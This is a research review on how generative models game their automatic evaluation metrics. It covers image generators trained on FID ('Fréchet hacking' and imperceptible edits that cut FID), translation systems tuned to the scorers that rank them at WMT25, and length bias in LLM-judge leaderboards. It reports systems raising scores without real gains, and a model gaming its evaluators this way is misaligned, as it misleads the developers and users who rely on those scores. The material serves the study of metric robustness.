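FD-loss works with any network that turns images into features. Yang and colleagues repeated the training with ConvNeXt-v2, a newer classifier, and with DINOv2. They also used MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, and SigLIP2, which learns from images with captions, as CLIP does.

Raw distances in these spaces are not comparable, since the validation photographs score 56.87 with ConvNeXt-v2 and 0.04 with MAE. The researchers therefore divided each distance by the one for real photographs, as *FeaTok* does:

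FDr = distance(generated, training photographs) / distance(validation photographs, training photographs).

FDr6 is the average of this ratio over Inception-v3, ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP2 and CLIP. The table gives the results for pMF-B.

| Feature spaces used in training | FID | CLIP ratio | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 3.31 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
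| ConvNeXt-v2 | 1.64 | 19.66 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP2, Inception-v3 and MAE | 0.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training on SigLIP2 more than doubled FID and more than halved FDr6. Yang and colleagues looked at samples and judged the Inception version better than the base model but not the best. Versions trained on the newer networks produced objects with better structure despite their higher FID.

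FDr6 is biased here because its average includes every space used in training. For the SigLIP2 version, the SigLIP2 ratio fell from 31.03 to 3.61, which accounts for 58% of the improvement in FDr6. Inception-v3 supplies only 2% of the base model's total, so FDr6 would hardly change if FID fell to zero. The CLIP column is a fairer test because none of these versions trained on CLIP, and it ranks them in nearly the same order as FDr6 does. But CLIP and SigLIP2 learned from similar material and may miss the same flaws.

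FID and FDr6 moved in opposite directions when the researchers used FD-loss to make the image generator JiT work in one pass through its network. JiT normally removes noise over 50 steps, which takes 200 passes. When the smallest model, JiT-B, was trained with Inception features alone, its FID improved from 3.71 to 0.76, while its FDr6 worsened from 15.65 to 22.48. The two larger sizes showed the same pattern. Some loss of quality is to be expected when a generator does a two-hundredth of the work, but FID indicated an 80% improvement.

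For JiT-H, the largest size, the result depended heavily on the held-out evaluator. The MAE ratio rose from 5.65 to 13.21 and the SigLIP2 ratio from 11.91 to 20.70, but the CLIP ratio fell slightly, from 20.40 to 19.44. A developer who checked only with CLIP would have missed that the model got worse on the other two.

Yang and colleagues also deliberately pushed the Inception-based scores to an extreme. They trained pMF-B at 100 times their usual learning rate and included Inception Score in the training objective. This older metric is high when the classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary across the set. The resulting model had an Inception Score of 660, against 232 for real photographs, and an FID of 2.09, still well below the base model's 3.31. Its pictures had clear artefacts and unnatural colours, and its FDr6 rose to 50.66.

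### The versions that people judged

Yang and colleagues argue that FD-loss also brings real gains, and they tested this with human raters. Seventeen people cast 2,929 valid votes. In each trial, they saw two nine-picture grids from the same ImageNet class and chose the one with higher visual fidelity or called a tie. The raters preferred the version trained with FD-loss to its base model in all three generator families tested: pMF, JiT and iMF, which works on compressed images. Each generator ran at the settings that gave it its lowest FID.

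The trained generators that raters judged in this study all used SigLIP2, Inception-v3 and MAE together, and none was trained on Inception alone. The votes therefore support training on several feature spaces, but they are not evidence about the record FID of 0.81 or the JiT-B model whose FDr6 got worse. The evidence on those two results comes from the other feature spaces and the researchers' own impressions.

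In a second set of trials, raters compared generators with real validation photographs. The largest pMF model did best of the generators but still lost to the photographs, even though its FID of 0.77 was less than half of theirs. Its FDr6 of 1.89 was closer to the raters' verdict, but that score is an average over six spaces. The average ratio was 1.09 in the three spaces used for training, about the same as for real photographs, and 2.69 in the other three.

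### How FID scores a single image

Each image affects FID only through the mean and covariance of the whole set. Erbach, Narnhofer and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate in the Right Order*, calculated how fast FID falls when a small share of images with given features joins the set. With a single feature z, their formula reduces to

credit(z) = 2(μ_r − μ_g)(z − μ_g) + (σ_r/σ_g − 1)((z − μ_g)² − σ_g²),

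where r stands for real and g for generated. The first term is positive for an image that moves the generated average towards the real one. The second favours unusual images if the generated set varies too little and typical ones if it varies too much.

In the earlier example, seat belts appear in 30% of real portraits and 10% of generated ones. A portrait with a seat belt gets a credit of 0.74 and one without gets −0.08, regardless of the quality of the face. Training on FID therefore leads the generator to draw more seat belts, just as selection would pick more portraits that contain them. With 2,048 features, the credit also depends on many properties that affect quality, so training on FID can improve the pictures too.

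Erbach and colleagues used this credit as a reward. Their generator, MAR-B, fills in an image patch by patch, normally in random order. They left the generator unchanged and trained a second network to choose the order. FID fell by 32%, from 4.09 to 2.78. As a check, they also averaged the Fréchet ratios over the five spaces other than Inception, which fell by only 3%, from 13.69 to 13.28.

A comparison in the same study suggests what a genuine gain would look like. When the order stayed random and the generator erased and redid some randomly chosen patches, with no reward involved, FID fell by 7% and the five-space average by 6%. Erbach and colleagues reasonably conclude that their trained network's gains do not come only from exploiting the reward, since the other spaces also improved. But most of the network's improvement in FID did not carry over to those spaces.

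The largest contribution to FID can also come from something mostly unrelated to quality. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, split the distance into contributions from separate directions in feature space. They compared images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with COCO's photographs of everyday scenes. One of the 2,048 directions accounted for 24% of the FID, and it corresponded mainly to simplicity of composition. The generator tended to show a single clean subject where the photographs showed cluttered scenes. The same direction accounted for two thirds of the rise in FID that extra denoising steps cause on COCO. A generator trained on FID against COCO could therefore lower its score considerably by adding clutter.

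### Fréchet hacking

In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call training "Fréchet hacking" when it keeps lowering the target distance while visual quality and the distances in other feature spaces stagnate or get worse. To demonstrate the underlying weakness, they froze the generator pMF-B and trained a single noise pattern to add to its images, with a lower FID as the only goal. FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56, even though the noise is plainly visible as fine-grained artefacts.

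They then tracked JiT-B as it trained on Inception features. Between 50,000 and 75,000 steps, the Inception ratio fell by 29.4% and the CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%. A developer watching FID would have continued the run, although the pictures were getting worse by the CLIP measure.

Gao and colleagues blame the fixed feature space. A frozen network ignores some differences between real and generated images, and these stay unpenalised for as long as training lasts. Adding more frozen networks narrows the gap without closing it. Their remedy, AdvFD, keeps the three frozen networks from Yang and colleagues' best version and adds a fourth that goes on learning. Training alternates between two steps:

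1. The generator changes to reduce the Fréchet distance in all four feature spaces.
2. The generator stays fixed while the fourth network changes to increase the distance between real and generated images in its own space.

This resembles a GAN, but a discriminator usually gives each image a single score, while the fourth network gives a list of features for the Fréchet formula to compare.

In the second step, the network can increase the distance just by scaling up its features. Doubling them all quadruples the distance without revealing any new difference. Gao and colleagues prevent this by whitening, which shifts and rescales the features so that those of real images have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlations. Multiplying every feature by a constant then has no effect on the distance.

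The table gives their results for JiT-B. The last column averages the ratios for ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2 and CLIP, which none of these versions used in training.

| Training method | FID | FDr6 | Three other spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD-loss | 1.00 | 5.53 | 8.45 |
| FD-loss, trained for longer | 1.71 | 7.70 | 8.63 |
| FD-loss with a fourth, frozen network | 1.62 | 11.02 | 8.71 |
| AdvFD without whitening | 10.69 | 58.50 | 40.54 |
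| AdvFD | 0.79 | 3.92 | 6.03 |

The second row had the same training time as AdvFD, so the gain does not come from extra computation. FID itself got worse, so this is not an example of Fréchet hacking. Unstable training seems a more likely explanation.

AdvFD also helped the larger models. For JiT-L, the average over the three other spaces fell from 5.46 to 3.20. The gains were smaller on pMF, where FD-loss had already done better. For the largest pMF model, the average fell from 2.69 to 2.50.

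These three spaces are not quite held-out evaluators. Gao and colleagues tried four strengths for the new term on JiT-B, and the one they adopted for JiT had the lowest average in these spaces. This choice probably had a small effect, because even the weakest setting lowered the average from 8.45 to 7.34. The lack of a human study is a more serious gap. The published samples look cleaner than those from FD-loss, but the researchers chose which ones to show. Yang and colleagues themselves warned that a low FDr6 might only mean "a broader but still hackable automatic metric".

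FDr6 has meanwhile become a target itself. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation*, replaced the single Gaussian in FD-loss with a mixture of several, which can describe the features in more detail. They trained with the same three networks and lowered FDr6 from 1.89 to 1.45 for the largest pMF model and from 2.65 to 1.64 for the largest JiT model. *Amortized Moment Matching for Visual Generation* (2026) also builds on FD-loss, and *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss* (2026) applies it to medical images, where a realistic-looking error could matter more than in everyday pictures.

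### Invisible edits and sorted features

The noise that Gao and colleagues added is visible, but someone can also lower FID with changes too small to see. Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, a paper from Google DeepMind, began with a mathematical construction. Suppose the features of real images have mean μ and vary along 2,048 perpendicular directions u_i, with variance λ_i along each. Let a² be the sum of all these variances. For every direction, place two points at

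μ + a·u_i and μ − a·u_i,

and give each a weight of λ_i/(2a²). The points in each pair lie on opposite sides of μ, so the overall mean is μ. The variance along direction u_i is 2 × λ_i/(2a²) × a² = λ_i, as in the real data. These 4,096 weighted points therefore have an FID of exactly zero, although they look nothing like a cloud of real features.

The researchers then took 4,096 copies of one picture and adjusted the pixels of each copy to move its features towards one of the points. FID fell to 11.2% of its starting value. The copies still looked the same, and Berthet and colleagues had to magnify the differences 100 times to make them visible. Chen's noise images exploited the same fault, but here the pictures look normal and the set has no variety. Berthet and colleagues report only the ratio. Thousands of copies of one picture must start with a very high FID, so even 11% of that may not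 be a competitive score.

Their proposed metric, the Monge Inception Distance (MIND), compares the features themselves instead of their means and covariances. A program picks a random direction in feature space and records how far each image lies along it. It sorts the values for the real and generated images separately, pairs the two lists in order and averages the squared differences. It repeats this for up to 1,000 directions, averages the results and multiplies by about 6,000 to put the score in FID's usual range.

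Comparing sorted values can detect differences that the Fréchet distance misses. Suppose eight real images have the values −2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 along some direction, and eight generated ones have −1, −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, 1. Both lists have mean 0 and variance 1, so the Fréchet distance between them is zero. But if we pair the values in sorted order, each pair differs by 1, so the average squared difference is 1.

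In the experiment with the copied picture, the edits cut MIND to 31.1% of its starting value, a smaller relative drop than FID's. MIND likely still fell this far in part because high-dimensional data tend to look like a bell curve along a random direction, whatever their overall shape. In that case, the sorted values contain little information beyond the mean and variance, which the edits had matched.

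MIND calculated on 5,000 images also closely tracks FID calculated on 50,000, and the calculation is more than 100 times faster. Chen proposes another alternative, ZID, which compares a score with those obtained by randomly relabelling images as real or generated. The optimised noise scored 17.2, higher than all 499 random relabellings, whereas fresh photographs scored 0.86, which is not unusual for a random relabelling.

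Berthet and colleagues tested MIND with Inception-v3 features, so matching the number of seat belts would probably lower MIND, as it lowered KID. MIND can also be computed with features from other networks, including CLIP and DINOv2, but the choice of network then matters as much as it did for FD-loss.

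## Translation systems tuned to the scorers that rank them

The main annual machine translation competition, at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), has ranked the same systems by automatic scores and by human judgement, so the two can be compared directly. In 2025 one entry came first in the automatic ranking for nearly every language pair, but human evaluators usually placed it between second and seventh. Its developers had trained it using scorers closely related to those behind the automatic ranking. A system can also exploit a scorer without further training, by using it to choose among candidate translations. Researchers have studied this simpler case in more detail.

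### Scores from programs and from people

BLEU, the standard metric for many years, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference, usually a professional translator's version. chrF does much the same with sequences of characters. Both give low scores to good translations that use different words from the reference, so since about 2020 researchers have trained neural networks to predict human ratings. COMET takes the source text, the translation and a reference, while BLEURT takes only the translation and the reference. XCOMET, a later COMET model, also marks likely errors. MetricX predicts an error score from 0 to 25, so lower is better. Quality estimation scorers, such as CometKiwi, need only the source and the translation, so they work where nobody has written a reference.

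Human ratings mostly follow one of two protocols. Under MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), professional translators mark each error and give it a severity and a category, such as mistranslation or grammar. A formula turns these marks into a score, typically with 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one, so lower scores are better. Under ESA (Error Span Annotation), evaluators mark errors as major or minor without categories, then score the passage themselves from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

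### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

A translation model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at each step and produces one translation. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding produces many and lets a scorer choose:

1. The model generates n translations of the same sentence, with some randomness in the choice of words.
2. Each translation serves in turn as a stand-in reference, and the scorer compares every candidate with it.
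3. The program averages each candidate's scores and keeps the candidate with the best average.

In symbols, it picks the candidate h with the highest value of

(1/n) Σ u(h, y_j),

where y_1 to y_n are the stand-in references and u is the scorer. "Risk" here means expected loss. Nobody knows the correct translation, so the model's own outputs represent what it might be.

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) give an example of how this can go wrong in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. A customer has phoned to ask whether an order has shipped, and a Chinese sentence reports the seller's reply that it hasn't but can go out in the afternoon. The simplified version below uses made-up candidates and scores.

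- A: The seller said it hadn't shipped yet and would go out in the afternoon.
- B: The seller said it wasn't in stock yet and would ship in the afternoon.
- C: The seller said they didn't have it in stock yet but could ship it this afternoon.

| Candidate | Compared with A | Compared with B | Compared with C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.72 | – | 0.90 | 0.81 |
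| C | 0.68 | 0.88 | – | 0.78 |

B wins, although only A is correct, because B and C contain the same mistake and each scores high when the other serves as the reference. A scorer that doesn't take the Chinese source as input cannot correct this.

In one real case, MetricX and XCOMET both selected an out-of-stock translation from 128 candidates, and a human rater deducted 10 points from it for accuracy errors. The greedy translation had no accuracy errors. Even with a genuine reference, MetricX gave the wrong translation an error score of 0.26 and the greedy one 0.66, where lower is better. CometKiwi and COMET-22, the 2022 version of COMET, both scored the wrong translation below the greedy one.

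With 128 candidates, MBR needs 128 × 128 = 16,384 comparisons per sentence. Quality estimation decoding, which is ordinary best-of-n selection, needs only 128 ratings.

### Better scores without better translations

Kovacs and colleagues generated 128 translations per sentence with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and repeated the selection with many scorers. The table shows average results over 14 language pairs for selection with the reference-based MetricX or its quality estimation version.

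| Scorer used for evaluation | Greedy | MetricX chooses | MetricX-QE chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 82.3 | 85.5 | 84.4 |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 76.8 | 79.0 | 78.3 |
| COMET-22 | 85.2 | 84.9 | 84.4 |
| BLEURT | 77.3 | 76.6 | 75.6 |
| chrF | 57.2 | 50.3 | 49.3 |
| BLEU | 26.4 | 18.1 | 17.6 |

Selection with MetricX cut the MetricX error score by 58%. Scores from XCOMET and CometKiwi, which were not used in the selection, also improved.

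Human raters found no general improvement over greedy decoding when translations were selected with any of the eight individual scorers tested. The raters used MQM to judge translations of 400 passages in each of six language pairs, with one rater scoring all versions of a given passage. Selection sometimes made the translations significantly worse, as with MetricX for Chinese to English and MetricX-QE for English to Malayalam.

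The error categories suggest a reason. On Chinese user reviews, selection with MetricX reduced fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 points per passage but raised accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. Results varied by type of text, and for English to German the total error score fell slightly on reviews, social media posts and speech.

An ensemble of scorers did better. The researchers ranked the 128 candidates by each scorer and kept the one with the best average rank. Their most successful ensemble combined neural scorers such as MetricX, COMET-22 and BLEURT with overlap measures such as BLEU and chrF. Raters judged its choices significantly better than greedy translations overall, and it had the best result in every language pair except English to Hindi.

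The arithmetic of selection shows why this can work. In the earlier example, with equal variances for quality and error, half of the gain was real. Averaging k such scorers, whose errors have correlation r with one another, leaves this fraction of the error variance:

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

Averaging ten scorers with independent errors cuts the error variance to 10% of a single scorer's, which raises the real share of the gain from 50% to 91%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 55%, and the real share reaches only 65%. Adding more scorers of the same kind therefore helps much less than adding different kinds. The ensemble averaged ranks rather than scores, but the same reasoning roughly applies.

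### An earlier study that found a real gain

In 2021, Markus Freitag, who also worked on the 2024 study, and other Google researchers tested MBR decoding in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, using BLEURT to choose among candidate translations between English and German. Human evaluators rated the chosen translations significantly better than the usual output. BLEU fell in that study too, so a lower BLEU score does not by itself show that a higher neural score is misleading.

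Kovacs and colleagues think the main difference is that translation models have improved. Professional references were still better than machine translations in earlier studies, but their raters preferred Gemini's greedy translations to the references in all six language pairs. Past gains from MBR may have come mostly from better fluency and style. A modern language model already writes fluently, so selection has less to improve, while the scorer's errors do as much damage as before. This also fits the arithmetic of selection, because a smaller share of the gain is real when the candidates differ less in quality.

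They also considered whether the scorers had struggled with unfamiliar kinds of text, such as speech transcripts and social media posts, but found no clear effect. Another possibility is that BLEURT is better for selecting translations. They had no human ratings of translations chosen by BLEURT, so they checked how well its scores matched the ratings they did have, and concluded that it would probably not have done much better. Their figures leave some room for doubt, because BLEURT's scores correlated better with the ratings than MetricX's did for English to German, one of the language pairs in the 2021 study. Both correlations were low, at 0.134 for BLEURT and 0.089 for MetricX.

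The improvement in translation models still seems the most likely explanation, though nobody has tested it by using the same scorer and raters to evaluate an old model and a new one. The 2024 result also comes from a single model, and only one person rated each translation.

### Metric interference

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) studies two forms of "metric interference", the use of the same or related metrics both to build a system and to evaluate it.

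The milder form of this tuning is using a scorer to filter training data. In one study, researchers trained copies of a small language model, Gemma-2B, each on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. One copy got a random sample, and each of the others got the examples that a particular quality estimation scorer rated highest. For English to Chinese, filtering with CometKiwi raised BLEU from 21.7 to 26.2. BLEU played no part in the filtering, so much of this gain is probably real. But each filtered copy did best on the scorer that had chosen its data, or on a related one, so it was impossible to tell from the scores which filter was best.

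MBR decoding had a stronger effect. When it used COMET to choose among 20 English-to-Chinese candidates from the translation model Tower-v2, the COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, while BLEU fell from 44.5 to 40.2 and BLEURT fell slightly. A lead of more than one COMET point normally implies that people would prefer the higher-scoring system in over 90% of comparisons, but interference makes that rule unusable.

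Pombal and colleagues looked at individual passages to see where the extra points came from. As a control, they replaced the Tower model with one ten times larger, and COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of passages. When they instead used COMET to select translations, this share fell to about 63%, and in roughly a third of passages COMET rose while chrF fell. Where chrF did not change, COMET still rose by almost 2 points on average. Selecting with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, but by less. COMET scores were also inflated relative to human scores from the 2024 WMT competition.

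LLM judges have the same problem. Selecting translations with Prometheus 2, a language model built for grading, raised the Prometheus 2 score from 3.54 to 4.06 for Chinese to English, while the COMET score fell from 81.6 to 80.8.

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust, which requires no human ratings. It trains a regression model on translations from a system that did not use COMET, to predict their COMET scores from several other metrics. For a system that did use COMET, the predicted score then replaces the measured one. This lowers the COMET score if it is unusually high given the other metrics.

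The researchers tested MintAdjust on an entry to WMT's 2024 competition, a version of Tower-v2 that used COMET for MBR decoding. It had come first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics, but not with human evaluators. They measured how closely each metric's ranking, including its statistical confidence, agreed with the human ranking, with 1 as perfect agreement. Plain COMET scored 0.8277 and MintAdjust 0.8278, so the correction made almost no difference overall. Among the strongest systems, COMET scored 0.678 and MintAdjust 0.685. A version built from a different set of metrics and trained on more systems reached 0.866, but this was the best of many combinations that the researchers compared on the same test data. The other metrics are often inflated too, which limits how much researchers can learn from them about COMET.

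### The WMT25 competition

For the 2025 competition, 36 teams submitted systems, and the organisers added 24 models and online services. People could not judge them all, so the organisers first computed an automatic ranking called AutoRank. According to Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, it normally combined five scorers:

- CometKiwi-XL, which uses no reference;
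- MetricX-24 and XCOMET-XL, which do;
- GPT-4.1 and Command A, two large language models that graded translations using a prompt called GEMBA-ESA, modelled on the human ESA protocol.

These scorers use different scales, so the organisers rescaled each result:

z = (score − median) / (highest score − 25th percentile).

They averaged the z values and rescaled the averages so that the best system got 1 and the worst got N, the number of systems. The table shows this calculation for two systems' English-to-Egyptian-Arabic scores from Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*. The systems are Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Shy-hunyuan-MT (Shy for short), from the Chinese company Tencent.

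| Scorer | Shy | Gemini | Shy, rescaled | Gemini, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.658 | 0.552 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| MetricX-24 (closer to 0 is better) | −5.7 | −7.6 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| XCOMET-XL | 0.388 | 0.267 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| Command A as judge | 76.3 | 79.5 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 75.0 | 84.5 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Average | | | 0.62 | 0.32 |

Shy had the highest average of all 37 systems and got an AutoRank of 1.0, while Gemini got 5.6. Human evaluators gave Shy 3.2 out of 100 and Gemini 60.6.

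This gap is extreme, and tuning to the scorers is probably not its main cause. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian Arabic the task required, and other entries with good automatic ranks also got human scores below 5. Scorers that aren't told the target language can easily miss this error. The GEMBA-ESA prompt names the language, which may be why both LLM judges ranked Gemini higher.

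The organisers also used AutoRank to choose which systems people would judge, normally 18 per language pair. They took the eight highest-ranked systems in the "constrained" category, for open models with at most 20 billion parameters, and filled the remaining places from the rest. Systems that weren't chosen kept their automatic rank as the official result. An inflated score could therefore push another team's system out of the human evaluation.

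In the preliminary report, Kocmi and colleagues warned that some teams had optimised their systems for the metrics used to rank them. They had included GEMBA-ESA partly to reduce the advantage of systems that use a scorer to select outputs, but some teams had used GEMBA-ESA itself as a reward in training.

Shy's developers openly described their rewards. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, give the formula

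reward = 0.2 × BLEU + 0.4 × XCOMET + 0.4 × DeepSeek,

where the last term is a grade from the language model DeepSeek-V3. They used this reward to train the translation model, then used it again to train a second model that selects or combines five candidate translations. Tencent's *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025), which describes the company's closely related translation models, specifies XCOMET-XXL, a larger version of the scorer in AutoRank, and says that the DeepSeek prompts were adapted from GEMBA. It also reports filtering training data with CometKiwi. Of AutoRank's five scorers, only MetricX had no close relative in this process.

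Shy came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except English to Bhojpuri. The text of the system paper claims first place in all 31 directions, but its results table lists an AutoRank of 11.5 for Bhojpuri. The Bhojpuri ranking used only chrF++, a variant of chrF, because the neural scorers are unproven for the language. Human evaluators ranked Shy last for this pair, with a score of 1.7.

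The next table gives results for three more typical language pairs. In each cell, the first number is the AutoRank (lower is better) and the second is the human ESA score (higher is better).

| System | English–Czech | English–Japanese | English–Estonian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 / 87.1 | 1.0 / 79.9 | 1.0 / 70.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.4 / 88.7 | 2.5 / 85.8 | 2.5 / 78.8 |
| Wenyiil | 4.5 / 82.4 | 3.0 / 84.4 | 2.6 / 72.6 |
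| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 / 80.8 | 2.9 / 83.7 | 3.0 / 72.2 |
| Laniqo | 8.8 / 66.1 | 9.5 / 67.8 | 5.2 / 48.6 |
| Professional reference | – / 84.5 | – / 89.2 | – / 83.1 |

Gemini was in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs that people judged. Shy's median rank among the machine systems was fourth, well below its automatic rank but still impressive for a model with 7 billion parameters. It also won 10 language pairs in the constrained category. Much of its high automatic score evidently reflected real quality.

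Kocmi and colleagues say only that the discrepancy "may be due to" the rewards. The individual scores support this explanation. For English to Czech, Shy scored higher than Gemini on all three trained scorers, including XCOMET-XL (0.639 to 0.574), but both LLM judges and the human evaluators preferred Gemini. Among the systems that people judged in Czech, Laniqo, which used MBR decoding and quality estimation, had the second-highest XCOMET-XL score, but the human evaluators ranked it near the bottom and both LLM judges gave it the lowest score.

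However, a system can use a scorer without a drop like Shy's. Algharb and Wenyiil both used MBR decoding and quality estimation, and human evaluators ranked Algharb first for English to Chinese, ahead of Shy. Proving that the rewards caused Shy's drop would require training a second version of the model without them and including it in the same human evaluation.

The human scores contain errors too. The English-to-Japanese evaluation involved 40 people, and the correlation between two evaluators' scores was only 0.28. A single person judged English to Czech, so the organisers could not calculate agreement. Averaging over several hundred passages removes much of the random variation between passages, but it does not remove the consistent preferences of a single evaluator. Shy's small deficit in Czech is therefore weaker evidence than its larger ones in Japanese and Estonian.

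### Training on scorers in 2026, and WMT26

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, trained language models to translate into languages with few reference translations, so they had to rely on quality estimation, which scores a translation without a reference. When they used these scores as the only reward, some models ended up repeating the source sentence.

They traced this to gaps in the scorers. In one example, the task was to translate an English sentence into Chinese. MetricX, on which scores closer to zero are better, gave −2.36 to a translation in the wrong language, Korean, and −2.91 to a Chinese one that contained the whole translation twice. A Chinese version with invented extra content scored best, at −2.05.

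Other scorers may have different weaknesses. When the WMT25 organisers tested CometKiwi-XL on copied source text, the copies averaged 0.23 and the reference translations 0.55.

To close the gaps, Liu and colleagues changed the reward. An output in the wrong language gets −25, the worst possible MetricX score. Any other output gets

MetricX + 20 × F1,

where F1 measures how well the words of the source and the translation match up. It combines precision, the share of translated words with a counterpart in the source, and recall, the share of source words with a counterpart in the translation. Suppose a 10-word sentence becomes a 14-word translation, and 10 of those words have counterparts. Precision is 10/14, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.83. The four extra words cost the translation 3.3 points, far more than the 0.86 by which the embellished version beat the repeated one on MetricX.

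The researchers report large gains across 1,414 language directions. MetricX was both part of the reward and one of the evaluation metrics, which is metric interference, but they also evaluated the translations with a version of BLEU, an LLM judge and human evaluators.

*Translation with Thought* (2026) reports that training only on COMET-type rewards raised those scores while BLEU fell rapidly, as the model produced vague paraphrases or copied words from the source. When BLEU was added to the reward, both scores rose. The translations may well have improved, but the rise in BLEU is weak evidence of this because BLEU was now a training target rather than a held-out evaluator.

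WMT changed its competition rules for 2026. It announced that it would publish no preliminary automatic ranking and would have people judge every entry, except obviously broken systems and perhaps the weakest unconstrained ones if too many teams entered (WMT, 2026). It also planned a contrastive evaluation, in which people compare different systems' translations of the same passage. *Pterodactyl* (2026), which describes an entry to that year's task for automatic evaluators, confirms that WMT26 used a contrastive form of ESA for the first time.

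Teams still select translations with automatic judges. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates a pool of candidates, has language models compare them in pairs and submits the one with the most votes. In the team's tests on the WMT25 data, this worked clearly better than scoring each candidate separately. Under the new rules, a translation that the judges overrate no longer helps a system reach the human evaluation.

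## Longer and better-formatted answers on LLM-judge leaderboards

Most questions people ask chatbots have no single right answer, so since 2023 several leaderboards have relied on an LLM judge to decide which chatbot answers best. The judges tend to favour long answers with lists and bold text. On one leaderboard, a model's win rate rose from 50.0% to 64.3% when researchers told it to answer in more detail. Statistical corrections for length and formatting remove much of this effect, but they cannot distinguish padding from useful detail, and other kinds of edit still raise scores.

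### Three leaderboards

| | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard-Auto | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805 | 500 | 80, each with a follow-up |
| Reference answers from | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 (March 2023) | none needed |
| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 |
| Judge's output | probability that the new answer is better | preference on a five-point scale | grade out of 10 for each turn |
| Final score | average probability, as a win rate | win rate | average of 160 grades |

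AlpacaEval's prompts are fairly simple English instructions, meant to represent what people asked an early chatbot called Alpaca. AlpacaEval shows the judge the two answers in random order.

Arena-Hard-Auto has harder prompts, taken from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) sorted 200,000 of these prompts into 4,000 topics and had GPT-4 Turbo rate each prompt on seven qualities, such as specificity and complexity. They then drew two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics. The judge writes its own solution before comparing the answers, and compares each pair twice, with the order swapped. Testing one model takes 1,000 judgements and costs about $20.

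In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote the MT-Bench questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. They also compared GPT-4's judgements with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human vote 85% of the time, while two people agreed 81% of the time. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% when the two chatbots were close in quality to nearly 100% when they were very unequal, so the judge is least reliable near the top of a leaderboard, where chatbots tend to be close.

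### One model, brief and wordy

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of length by running the same models with different instructions. One instruction was to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, and another was to answer "with as much detail as possible". Each cell in the table gives the judge's raw win rate in percent, followed by the win rate after the length correction explained below.

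| Model | Concise | Standard | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 / 41.9 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 64.3 / 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 / 21.6 | 15.8 / 30.2 | 23.2 / 33.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 23.0 | 18.3 / 23.7 | 24.6 / 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 18.2 | 15.7 / 25.3 | 24.4 / 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 / 15.8 | 9.2 / 19.3 | 12.8 / 22.0 |

GPT-4 Turbo's standard score is 50.0 by definition, because its own answers are the reference. When it was told to be brief, its score fell to 22.9, below the wordy versions of three weaker models. With the adjusted scores, the brief version is again well ahead of those three. Across all the models tested, the adjustment reduced the typical variation between a model's brief, standard and wordy versions from 25% of the score to 10%.

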